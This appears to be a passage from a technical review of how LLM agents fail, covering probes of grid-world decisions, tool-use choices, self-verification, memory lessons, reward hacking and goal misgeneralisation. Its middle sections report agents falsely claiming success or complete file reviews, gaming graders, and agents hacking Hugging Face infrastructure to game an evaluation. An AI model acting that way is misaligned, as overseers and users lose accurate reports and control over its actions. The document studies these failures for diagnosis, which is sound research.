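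When the model's preferred move changed, what it reported about the grid rarely changed at the same time. In 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the model about the four neighbouring walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers switching between right and wrong. In 161 cases the preference changed from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of them all six answers stayed right. But none of the six questions was about the route. An agent that knows where the walls are can still miscount the steps to the key, and its answers wouldn't show the mistake.

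To find out what controls the choice, the researchers first changed the text by taking the prompt from one decision and adding the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the other decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence that named the model's second-favourite move as correct changed its preferred move every time when the move it eventually made had a probability below 0.7, and 63% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

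These tests show that the agent's choice depends on the reasoning text. But a transplanted text also brings in false statements about walls and positions, so it could change the agent's beliefs about the grid as well as its choice. Surprisingly, the transplants worked about as well when they contained only the first 10% of the other reasoning, even though the eventual move normally has a probability of about 0.35 at that stage. This may be because the chosen pairs were not typical.

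The researchers then edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random direction of the same size. Replacing the whole state of those tokens at one layer with the state from another decision worked in 21% of cases.

The activations may still have mattered despite this failure. The edits changed only 12 tokens, and the model could still draw on all its earlier reasoning, often more than a thousand tokens. In addition, the probe that had worked well at this spot measured how decided the model was, not which move it favoured. Edits in other models have had much larger effects. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer token and changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases.

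### Deciding when to use a tool

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler choice between answering a question directly and calling a tool. They gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and 817 factual questions with a search tool.

Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model, so they first had each model answer every question ten times without tools. If it failed at least once, they counted the tool as needed. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it:

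| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Arithmetic: total mismatch | Factual questions: total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

Some of these mismatches aren't clearly mistakes. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs ($1-0.95^{10}$), and so of being counted as needing the calculator. Answering such a problem directly is often reasonable. Unnecessary calculator calls, which make up 92% of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches, use few resources. That model may prioritize accuracy over avoiding extra calls, which would be a matter of valuation.

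Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked fairly well, though need was harder to predict for factual questions. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal in the last layers at the final token of the question, just before the model acts, so moving along one hardly changes the reading on the other. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between them was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for factual questions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

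They interpret this as a sign that recognition of the need doesn't reach the action. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and the two labels were only weakly correlated. The arithmetic counts give a correlation between needing the tool and calling it of about 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on such different labels should point in different directions, so the angle between them is partly a result of the mismatch between the labels.

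Pushing activations along the "call" direction corrected 94 to 100% of the wrong decisions in arithmetic and 66 to 99% in factual questions. Cheng and colleagues didn't steer along the "need" direction, because no output directly shows what a model recognises. If strengthening the "need" signal left the rate of calls unchanged, that would be more direct evidence of a broken link than the angle between the two directions.

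### How probe errors move the blame

To locate the failures, Cheng and colleagues treated the "need" probe's output as what the model recognized. If the probe was right about the need but the model acted otherwise, they placed the failure between recognition and action. They report that this was by far the largest group of errors for both models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Their repair experiment can be used to check how much this depends on the probe. On questions the probe hadn't trained on, they forced the model to call the tool whenever the probe indicated a need and to answer directly otherwise. The model's action then always matched the probe, so the remaining mismatch between the action and the true need for the tool is the probe's error rate.

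When there are only two possible answers, a mismatch counts as a recognition failure only if the probe was wrong, so recognition failures can't outnumber probe errors. For Llama on factual questions, the mismatch rate was 28.7% and the probe error rate was 15.9%. Therefore at least 12.8 percentage points, or 45% of the mismatches, were failures between recognition and action. That share would be 100% if the probe's errors all occurred on questions where the model acted correctly.

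The last column of the table gives the share that would result from a useless probe that always answered "not needed", calculated from the full set of questions:

| Model and questions | Mismatch | Probe error | Minimum share between recognition and action | Share with a useless probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% | 43% |
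| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% | 48% |

For factual questions, these error rates alone don't establish that most failures came after recognition. Qwen's arithmetic result is also weak evidence, because even an uninformative probe would attribute nearly every failure to the action. Llama's arithmetic result is the strongest of the four. The paper doesn't report whether the diagram showing that most failures came after recognition excludes the probe's training questions. If it includes them, it overstates the probe's accuracy and attributes too many failures to the action.

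A very accurate probe can cause the opposite problem. Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on the model's real failures, so it may have learned which problems are hard for the model even if the model itself has no such estimate. If a model judges its own need wrongly on 40 of 100 problems and always acts on that judgement, every failure is a failure of recognition. But a probe could learn from the length of the numbers which problems the model gets wrong. If it erred on only 10 of the 100, it would wrongly place at least 30 of the 40 failures after recognition.

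The models' statements give some reason to take this possibility seriously. When Cheng and colleagues asked them whether they needed a calculator, the correlation between their answers and their real needs was only 0.07 to 0.23. Llama 3.1 8B said it did not need the search tool for any of the 817 factual questions. A model may fail to report something it knows, so it would be useful to test how well a probe does with only the text of the question.

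Following the probe cut the mismatches by 35 to 77%, so the repair is useful to developers even if the diagnosis of what the model recognised is wrong.

### Did the agent decide too early?

If a model settles on an action early, later reasoning may reach a better conclusion without changing the choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues decoded decisions about tool calls before the model had written any reasoning, sometimes with high confidence. Steering along the decoded direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

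In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after each sentence of their reasoning and looked for the largest jump in confidence. The jump came 43 to 68% of the way through the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, which fits the grid-world result, but only 13 to 23% of the way through in a Gemma model. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump in gpt-oss-20b's mathematics reasoning, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed a fifth of the numbers before it. They excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, so the result applies only where reasoning mattered.

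A model that settles on an answer early may have finished the useful work, so settling early isn't necessarily a fault. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether it is associated with bad reasoning by having another LLM search for logical flaws. On common-sense questions, that LLM found 0.47 flaws per answer when the model was confident from the start and 0.17 when its confidence grew gradually. On three harder benchmarks, answers with early confidence had only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws as the others. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

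Gai and colleagues' main example of such a contradiction is doubtful, though. The model had to pick the idea that a man called James might not like. It wrote that he would probably favour option D, then chose A. Gai and colleagues call this the opposite of its reasoning, but if James would favour D, the model was right to reject it. Some of the other contradictions may be mistakes by the LLM that checked the reasoning.

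Gai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward confidence that grows during reasoning and penalise confidence that is high at the start. On hard versions of a number puzzle, accuracy rose by 42 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the rate of flawed reasoning fell by 48 points. This is good evidence that the training method works, but the training may also have taught the models to reason better in ways unrelated to commitment.

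Models don't always commit to an answer early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could read the final answer very early when the question was easy recall, but on hard science questions the models seemed to work it out as they went. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can decline to act. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the decision was barely easier to read from activations than from the text, but at the end the AUC jumped to 0.98. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could often answer correctly at the prompt, then lost the answer while reasoning and settled on one only near the end.

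A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the point just before a model's reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time. The other identified the model's final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. In another model, on different questions, the final answer was easier to detect than the upcoming candidate. Okcu and colleagues avoided the need for such a probe by forcing the model to answer. The preferences in the grid world sharpened in almost the same way before the text had proposed any move.

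Early commitment probably doesn't explain most bad moves in the grid world, since the preference changed so often. It also can't explain the tool decisions, which the models made with their first token. Making the grid-world agent reason for longer, or cutting its reasoning short, isn't an obvious fix either. In the 46 decisions with belief reports, later text turned a bad preference into a good one 182 times and a good one into a bad one 161 times. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that stopping helps only if the current answer is more likely to be correct than the answer the model would eventually reach, so a developer has to estimate both probabilities at the same point.

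### Did the name of the option matter?

A model can also favour an option because of its name, as Llama did with the letter A in the matrix games. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), a model chose among three options with fixed payoffs, so trying each option once was enough to learn its payoff. Changing only the options' names took the model's choices from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst.

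The grid-world agent may have a similar bias. Before any reasoning, it gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.66 when that move was "right", 0.37 when it was "left", and 0.14 when it was "up" or "down". Decisions to move right also settled earliest. But all the runs used the same grid, and the route may have made moving right a sensible first guess. Running the agent on a mirrored grid would test this, because the agent would favor "left" if the route explains the preference and would still favor "right" if it is biased toward the word.

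A developer can correct a label bias by asking for the decision several times with the option names swapped, mapping each answer back to its original option, and averaging the results. This works when the names are arbitrary, like A and B. Swapping names that carry real information, such as "refundable", would make the prompt false. *Semantic Bandits* notes that associations with names are often useful and may be the reason for using a language model at all.

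### Was the information there but unused?

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons why a model doesn't act on what it knows. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless asked, or it may represent the information without any connection to the action. In the second case, asking the right question should help.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested for this failure in "System One" models, which pick an action from a list in a single pass without writing anything. Each model was asked for its next action and, separately, for facts about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. The six most accurate systems, including the reasoning model GPT-6.1, tested for comparison, got every fact right in 73 to 85% of the situations where they chose a wrong action.

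That range can't be taken as the share of failures that occurred in choosing an action, because the questions may have missed a fact that mattered. Li and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't involve the model. They group situations in which the questions have the same correct answers. The questions are sufficient only if, within each group, at least one action is correct in every situation. If two customers give the same airport and date, but only one needs a refundable ticket, questions about the airport and date can't determine which ticket to buy.

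Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of actions in three simulated environments. They found that between 34 and 96% of GPT-6.1's apparent errors after a correct reading were optimal actions that the answer key had left out.

They then built 1,200 situations that pass the sufficiency test. Each has four ordered rules, and the model must apply the first one whose condition holds. These are the shares of correct actions for three of the systems, including JEV, a commercial System One model:

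| What the model received | JEV | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full record of events | 79% | 80% | 93% |
| Only the relevant and irrelevant facts, as a list | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| The record plus the model's own answers about the facts | 97% | 96% | 93% |

JEV and Qwen could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when they had to do both at once. Reminding them of their own answers about the facts fixed most of these failures. Ordinary code that applied the rules to those answers did even better, choosing correctly more than 98% of the time for both models. The reminders barely helped GPT-6.1, because most of its errors came from misreading the facts, and its answers repeated those mistakes. Another model, Clef, often acted on true facts that were irrelevant to the rules. Removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points.

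This is stronger evidence than the grid-world or tool-use results that the models failed after reading the situation correctly, because it doesn't rely on probing activations or estimating the models' values. It still doesn't show which computation failed, and the models may have worked out some of the facts only when asked.

The same repair, giving systems the correct answers to all the factual questions, improved most of them by only 3 to 7 points across 2,783 less tidy situations from the main benchmark. In simulated household tasks, JEV improved by 5 points when Li and colleagues supplied every fact a planner would need, and by 16 when they supplied the next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object. When JEV chose wrongly, it had often failed to work out the sub-goal. But in 37% of its errors, it could name both the facts and the sub-goal correctly when asked separately.

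Adding correct information can even make the choice worse. In some household situations, Gemma-4-31B had already seen one object it needed but not another. When Li and colleagues gave it a list of relevant facts, including which places it hadn't searched yet, it often went searching instead of fetching the object it had seen. Its accuracy in these situations fell from 66% to 34%.

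## Did the agent misjudge the result, or learn the wrong thing from it?

An agent can choose well and still go wrong after it acts. If the flight agent mistakes a confirmation for an error message, its outcome evaluation has failed. If it reads the confirmation correctly but stores a false note about the customer, its learning has failed.

Two evaluators judge an agent's results. During a run, the agent checks its own work, for instance whether the payment went through and whether the task is done. During training, a reward function scores the agent's runs. Either evaluator can be wrong while the other is right, and they need different repairs. A developer can add a check after payment right away, but a better reward function has no effect until someone retrains the agent.

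A wrong judgement is also different from a wrong update after a correct judgement. Suppose the flight agent pays with a customer's card and then writes a note:

| | Sound update | Unsound update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | The site refuses an expired card. The agent notes that the card has expired. | The site refuses an expired card. The agent notes that the site takes no cards. |
| Wrong judgement | The site accepts the card, but the agent misreads the confirmation as a refusal. It notes that the site refused this card. | The agent makes the same misreading. It notes that the site takes no cards. |

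The two notes in the right-hand column are the same, so a developer can't tell from the agent's memory alone whether the agent misjudged the result, and has to go back to the run that produced the note. In the bottom left cell, the note is false even though it follows from what the agent thought had happened, so a better rule for writing notes wouldn't help.

### Comparing the agent's check with an outside one

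To test an agent's check, a researcher needs to know what the check showed and whether the work was correct at the time. The final grade isn't enough, because the agent may have changed the work after the check.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in ten agents that work by typing commands. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. LLM judges found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of the first checks it ran afterwards. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests. In one run, an agent had to complete a mathematical proof. Its first version failed both the official tests and the agent's own check, which was to compile the proof. The agent read the error message, changed one step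 and passed.

| Model | First solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions exposed by the agent's check | Exposed errors repaired | Passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 52% |

The agents nearly always ran some check, and when a solution failed a check, it was wrong 93% of the time. A pass was much less reliable, partly because the tasks were hard. If 80% of first solutions had been correct and the checks had been equally good, about 90% of the solutions that passed would have been correct.

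GPT-5.5's checks exposed a smaller share of its errors than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B's checks did of its own. This is probably because GPT-5.5's errors were subtler, while almost any check will catch an obvious error such as a program that doesn't start.

These figures combine misjudged results with other faults. The judges counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it. An exposed error that stayed unrepaired may mean that the agent misread the result, or that it understood the result but couldn't find a fix. An error that stayed hidden usually means that the agent ran the wrong test.

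Agents commonly seem to choose weak tests of whether their actions worked. In one case from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged success message set up by the experimenters, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. In another, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect.

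### Claims of success

An agent can also declare success despite a check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs. In almost half of the airline and retail failures, the agent's last message claimed success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, only 3% of failures ended this way. The customer's check may explain the lower share, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

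An agent's claims of success can be uninformative even when they are usually right. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. When the stronger agent declared success, it was right 80.7% of the time, but it solved 80.3% of all the tasks, so its declarations added almost nothing to what a user could have guessed in advance. The weaker agent was right only 44.9% of the time when it declared success, but that was higher than the 31.3% of tasks it solved, so its declarations carried some information. The weaker agent also admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did.

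A second LLM isn't necessarily a good outside check. The best of the five judges Advani tried distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUC of only 0.64, apparently because confident wording skewed its judgments. A simple classifier based on word counts reached about 0.83. All five judges are now old models, and newer ones may do better. Access to the right evidence also matters. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a separate judge made no false approvals when it could compare the work with a clear specification, but it made some when the measure of success was hidden from it. When the agent judged its own work, it accepted every claim in both cases.

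An agent can report a result falsely without having misjudged it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted within their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews it claimed that it had, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

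Each agent's record listed the files it had opened, so no information was missing. The agent may have lost track of what it had read, or it may have known about the gap and left it out of the report. A researcher could copy the run just before the final report and ask the copy which files remain unread. A correct answer would suggest that the agent knew about the gap, though the copy might have worked out the answer only when asked.

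Some agents judge a failure correctly and still don't adjust. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) examines 104 failed runs with two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one, an agent looked up a column in a table and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It tried another way of retrieving the data, which also failed, and kept trying until it ran out of attempts. The errors were clear, but the agent never used them to correct the name.

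In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) built an agent that makes such failures easier to locate. After every action, the agent answers separate prompts about whether the result fits the current subtask, whether the subtask is finished and whether the whole task is finished. A developer can correct one of these answers and rerun the agent from there.

### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

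A fault in training may not show up until long afterwards. Suppose a flight-booking agent consistently prefers cheap tickets to convenient ones. Its training reward may have counted the fare and ignored the airport. Or the reward may have correctly measured whether the trip suited the customer, but the cheapest flight also left from the right airport in every training task. In both cases, an agent that always bought the cheapest ticket would have earned full reward.

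The first case is reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score by doing something the designer didn't want. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where the reward was right in training but the agent learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. A developer can tell them apart by using the original reward function to score a run in which the agent misbehaved. A high score suggests that the reward function is wrong. If the score is low, the agent probably learned the wrong goal.

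The two failures also need different repairs. Training on more varied airports won't help if the reward ignores airports. If the reward is accurate but the cheap flight is also the convenient one in every training task, the agent needs tasks where the two differ, and rewriting the reward won't help.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Skalse and colleagues which suggests that reward hacking is hard to rule out. Two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the score on one while lowering it on the other. If an agent may follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when one is constant or both rank all policies the same way. So almost any imperfect reward can be hacked in principle. The result doesn't show that an agent will learn the hack in training, and other unhackable pairs exist when the choice of policies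 is narrower.

A model trained on a flawed reward may learn something broader than a single trick. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Højmark and others suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, sometimes at the expense of honesty. Such a model might report its work accurately when it expects the grader to check, and overstate it otherwise. The fault would then depend on the agent's beliefs about its grader as well as on its values. Smyth and colleagues also mention an incident in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The incident is clear evidence of gaming, but it doesn't establish which training reward, if any, produced the habit.

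*Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic evidence for goal misgeneralisation, which dates from 2022. Researchers trained agents to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and were trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them, including those they had no use for.

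*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how training produces such goals. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and tries to predict what an agent will pursue in a new environment from the sequence of its training stages. An earlier stage may have set the goal, so the final reward may not fully explain the agent's behaviour, even if that reward looks right.

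*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing the training situations differently can reduce the problem. Let $U(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in situation $\theta$. Training aims for

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\left[\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the regret of the whole policy in that situation. An agent that always runs right has no regret when the coin is at the end of the level, but a lot when the coin is elsewhere. The method therefore favours levels with the coin elsewhere, which are the ones that separate the two goals. Choosing the situations with the lowest reward can fail because it may pick levels where no policy could earn much.

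### What agents learn from their own runs

LLM agents can also learn by writing notes, without any change to their weights. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a correct judgement could still lead to a bad lesson. In 256 simulated jobs, such as exporting data, an agent could use either of two tools. A log of at least 180 earlier runs per tool showed that one was clearly more reliable. In a scripted run, the agent used the more reliable one, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the last result and one stored item, and chose a tool for the next run.

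These are averages over 11 models:

| Stored item | How often the model chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson written from a success of the same tool | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Failure lesson, with an instruction to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand | 7.5% |
| Failure lesson, with a neutral instruction and the option of recommending no change | 3.1% |

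The first three rows are a swap test. Only the stored item in the model's input changed, so the difference in results comes from the lesson. With the failure lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, and in those logs the effect was only about 4 percentage points. It was about 18 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably have suspected that the better tool was still broken.

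The effect also depended on whether the last run had succeeded. When it had, the failure lesson led to the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. A developer who tests a suspicious note after a successful run may therefore conclude that it's harmless.

Some lessons are true but too broad. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that such lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Their system tests each lesson before storing it. It would try the note "flies home from San Francisco" on trips where the note should help, trips where it might mislead the agent (such as a return from Seattle), and bookings the agent already handled well. If the lesson helps only in some cases, the system narrows it once and tests it again. With this procedure, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful. However, the system needs tasks that a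 program can grade, and it would approve a lesson that exploits a grading mistake.

An agent can also turn correct experience into bad lessons by rewriting its memory repeatedly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

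The drop from 100% probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had selected puzzles on which the model had done well. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, accuracy still fell from 58.5% to 38.5%, a large loss given that every solution was correct. Zhang and colleagues found that the model merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

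Deleting a faulty rule may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that the rule can shape the agent's later runs, and that the agent may then derive it again from the records of those runs. In four comparisons, agents that discarded each piece of guidance after using it succeeded 3 to 28 percentage points more often than agents that stored it. This favours temporary guidance, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from errors that reappeared.

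A false note isn't always the cause of a failure, either. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) emptied, scrambled or replaced what agents had stored. Performance dropped when they altered complete records of past runs, but usually changed little when they altered summarised lessons. With ReasoningBank on web tasks, removing the lessons lowered the success rate, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had little effect. Nakayashiki's results show that a lesson's content can matter, at least for some models and in a simple choice between two tools. A developer who finds a false note should therefore delete or replace it, rerun the agent and check whether its behaviour changes.

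### Tests of the learning stage

To do the same for something the agent learned in training, a developer has to examine the training itself. The easiest way is to compare checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. If the flight agent's preference for cheap tickets appears only after reinforcement learning begins, that phase is the most likely cause. If the preference was there before, the reward can't have created it, though it may have strengthened it. Each comparison requires only a set of test runs, but people outside the company that trained the model rarely have the checkpoints. The comparison shows when the change happened, but not which part of that phase caused it.

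Retraining with corrected feedback gives stronger evidence. The developer trains two copies from the same checkpoint, changing one thing for the second. The change is a corrected reward when testing for reward hacking, or added situations that separate the two goals when testing for goal misgeneralisation. Training is partly random, so both versions need several runs.

Luo and colleagues tried to improve their agents' checks. They let a model produce its first solution, had a stronger model take over to check and repair it, and trained the first model only on the stronger model's part. The training took more than 7,400 successful runs per model and a machine with eight high-end processors. The three models' success rates rose by 12.7 percentage points on average, but 5.5 of those points came from better first solutions, which the training hadn't directly targeted. So a gain from retraining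 one stage doesn't prove that the original fault was there.

A third approach traces a behaviour to individual training examples. Influence functions estimate what would have happened if one example had counted slightly more. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the unwanted action, $L(z)$ the training loss on example $z$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Then the estimated effect of giving $z$ more weight is

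$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

A large positive value means the example made the action more likely. For a large model, $H$ is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it, but they still have to process every candidate example. The formula also assumes a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own training data, so an early reward can change which examples exist later. The estimates are best used to choose which examples to remove before retraining.

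Testing notes is much cheaper. Nakayashiki's whole experiment, with about 124,000 requests to models, cost $543. Recording where each note came from also helps. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) argues that every stored lesson should link to its source run, because otherwise nobody can find out why the agent wrote it.

### The acting stage and the originating stage

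These tests matter because the stage where a fault shows up today may not be the stage that produced it. An audit should name both:

| Fault | Stage where it acts now | Stage that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers cheap flights because the training reward ignored the airport. | Valuation | Outcome evaluation, in training |
| The agent prefers cheap flights because cheap and convenient flights always coincided in training. | Valuation | Learning |
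| The agent assumes the wrong airport because it turned one trip into a general rule. | Representation | Learning |
| The agent thinks a site refused a card because it once misread a confirmation. | Representation | Outcome evaluation, in an earlier run |

The first two agents could behave identically, and a probe might find the same preference in both. An instruction to prioritize the right airport over a low fare could correct either one. But if the developer trains a new version with the same reward and tasks, the preference will probably return. To prevent that, the developer has to change the reward for the first agent and the training tasks for the second.

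A fault's origin is often harder to establish than the stage where it acts, and there may be more than one origin. The misread confirmation in the last row might itself result from a flaw in training. A developer can trace the causes back as far as the records allow, but each earlier cause needs its own evidence. If nobody has the checkpoints or the reward function, an auditor can still report that the fault acts in valuation and list its origin as unknown.

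## Do learned systems have boundaries between stages?

Blaming one stage for a failure assumes that the agent has separate stages. Engineers built separate stages into Uber's car and the captioning system, but not into a language model. Training adjusted the model's weights to improve its outputs, and may have combined valuing and choosing in one computation.

If the flight agent has a boundary between valuation and action selection, a researcher can make it give less weight to saving $80 without changing how it turns preferences into bookings. Without a boundary, the same change might also make it enter the wrong dates. "The valuation failed" could still describe the mistake, but a developer couldn't repair the valuation separately.

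### Changing one stage and not the other

In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, Sternberg (2003) turned this idea into a test for research on minds and brains. Two parts of a process are modules if each can change while the other stays the same. To show this, an experimenter needs one manipulation that affects only the first part and another that affects only the second.

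One of Sternberg's examples is an experiment by Smulders and others from 1995. People saw a digit that told them which hand to respond with. The experimenters either made the digit harder to read or required three keystrokes instead of one. They used brain recordings to split the reaction time at the moment when the motor cortex began to favour one hand:

| Change | Added time before that moment | Added time after it |
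|---|---|---|
| Harder digit | 34 ms | 1 ms |
| Three keystrokes | 4 ms | 21 ms |

The conclusion depends on the two small numbers as much as on the two large ones. Sternberg warns that failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. With 14 participants and a standard error of 8 ms, the effect measured at 1 ms could be as large as 18 ms, though Sternberg thinks the standard errors are probably too high.

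Separate stages can run at the same time. In another of Sternberg's examples, people chose which hand to use while they were still deciding whether to respond at all, and the experimenters could slow either process without slowing the other.

For an agent, a developer often has only the final success rate, which depends on every stage. To infer separate stages from it, the developer needs a rule for how they combine. In the earlier example with two repairs, the success rate was 50% without repairs, 55% with the first, 60% with the second and 90% with both. If success requires both stages to work and they fail independently, the rates multiply, so both repairs together should give $0.55\times0.60/0.50=66\%$. The actual rate was 24 points higher, which means that the stages aren't independent, or that hard bookings tend to make both fail. Even if the rates had multiplied exactly, that would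 be weak evidence for separate stages. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) replied to a later paper by Sternberg that two effects adding up in one combined measure don't show that there is more than one module.

Independence also comes in degrees. Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early AI, called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact only weakly. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The temperature $T_i$ of a cubicle follows

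$$\frac{dT_i}{dt}=\sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j-T_i)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room and close to zero for cubicles in different rooms. After a few hours, each room has an even temperature, almost regardless of the others. After a few days, the whole building does.

An agent's stages may likewise be nearly independent within one decision but not over a whole run. A bad valuation at step 3 determines which page the agent sees at step 4, and so affects the agent's representation at that step. Researchers should therefore test for boundaries within single decisions. Heat flow is also simpler than a neural network because it is linear. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity makes connected subsystems harder to separate. In a network, two stages might barely interact on most inputs but interact strongly on a few.

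### Swapping an internal state

Causal abstraction is a more direct test. A researcher writes down a simple model of the stages, finds the internal state that supposedly carries one stage's output, and swaps that state between runs. If the stage model is right, it predicts what the network does after the swap.

Suppose the flight agent first estimates the chance that a customer will cancel, then compares the expected loss on a $200 nonrefundable ticket with the extra cost of a refundable one:

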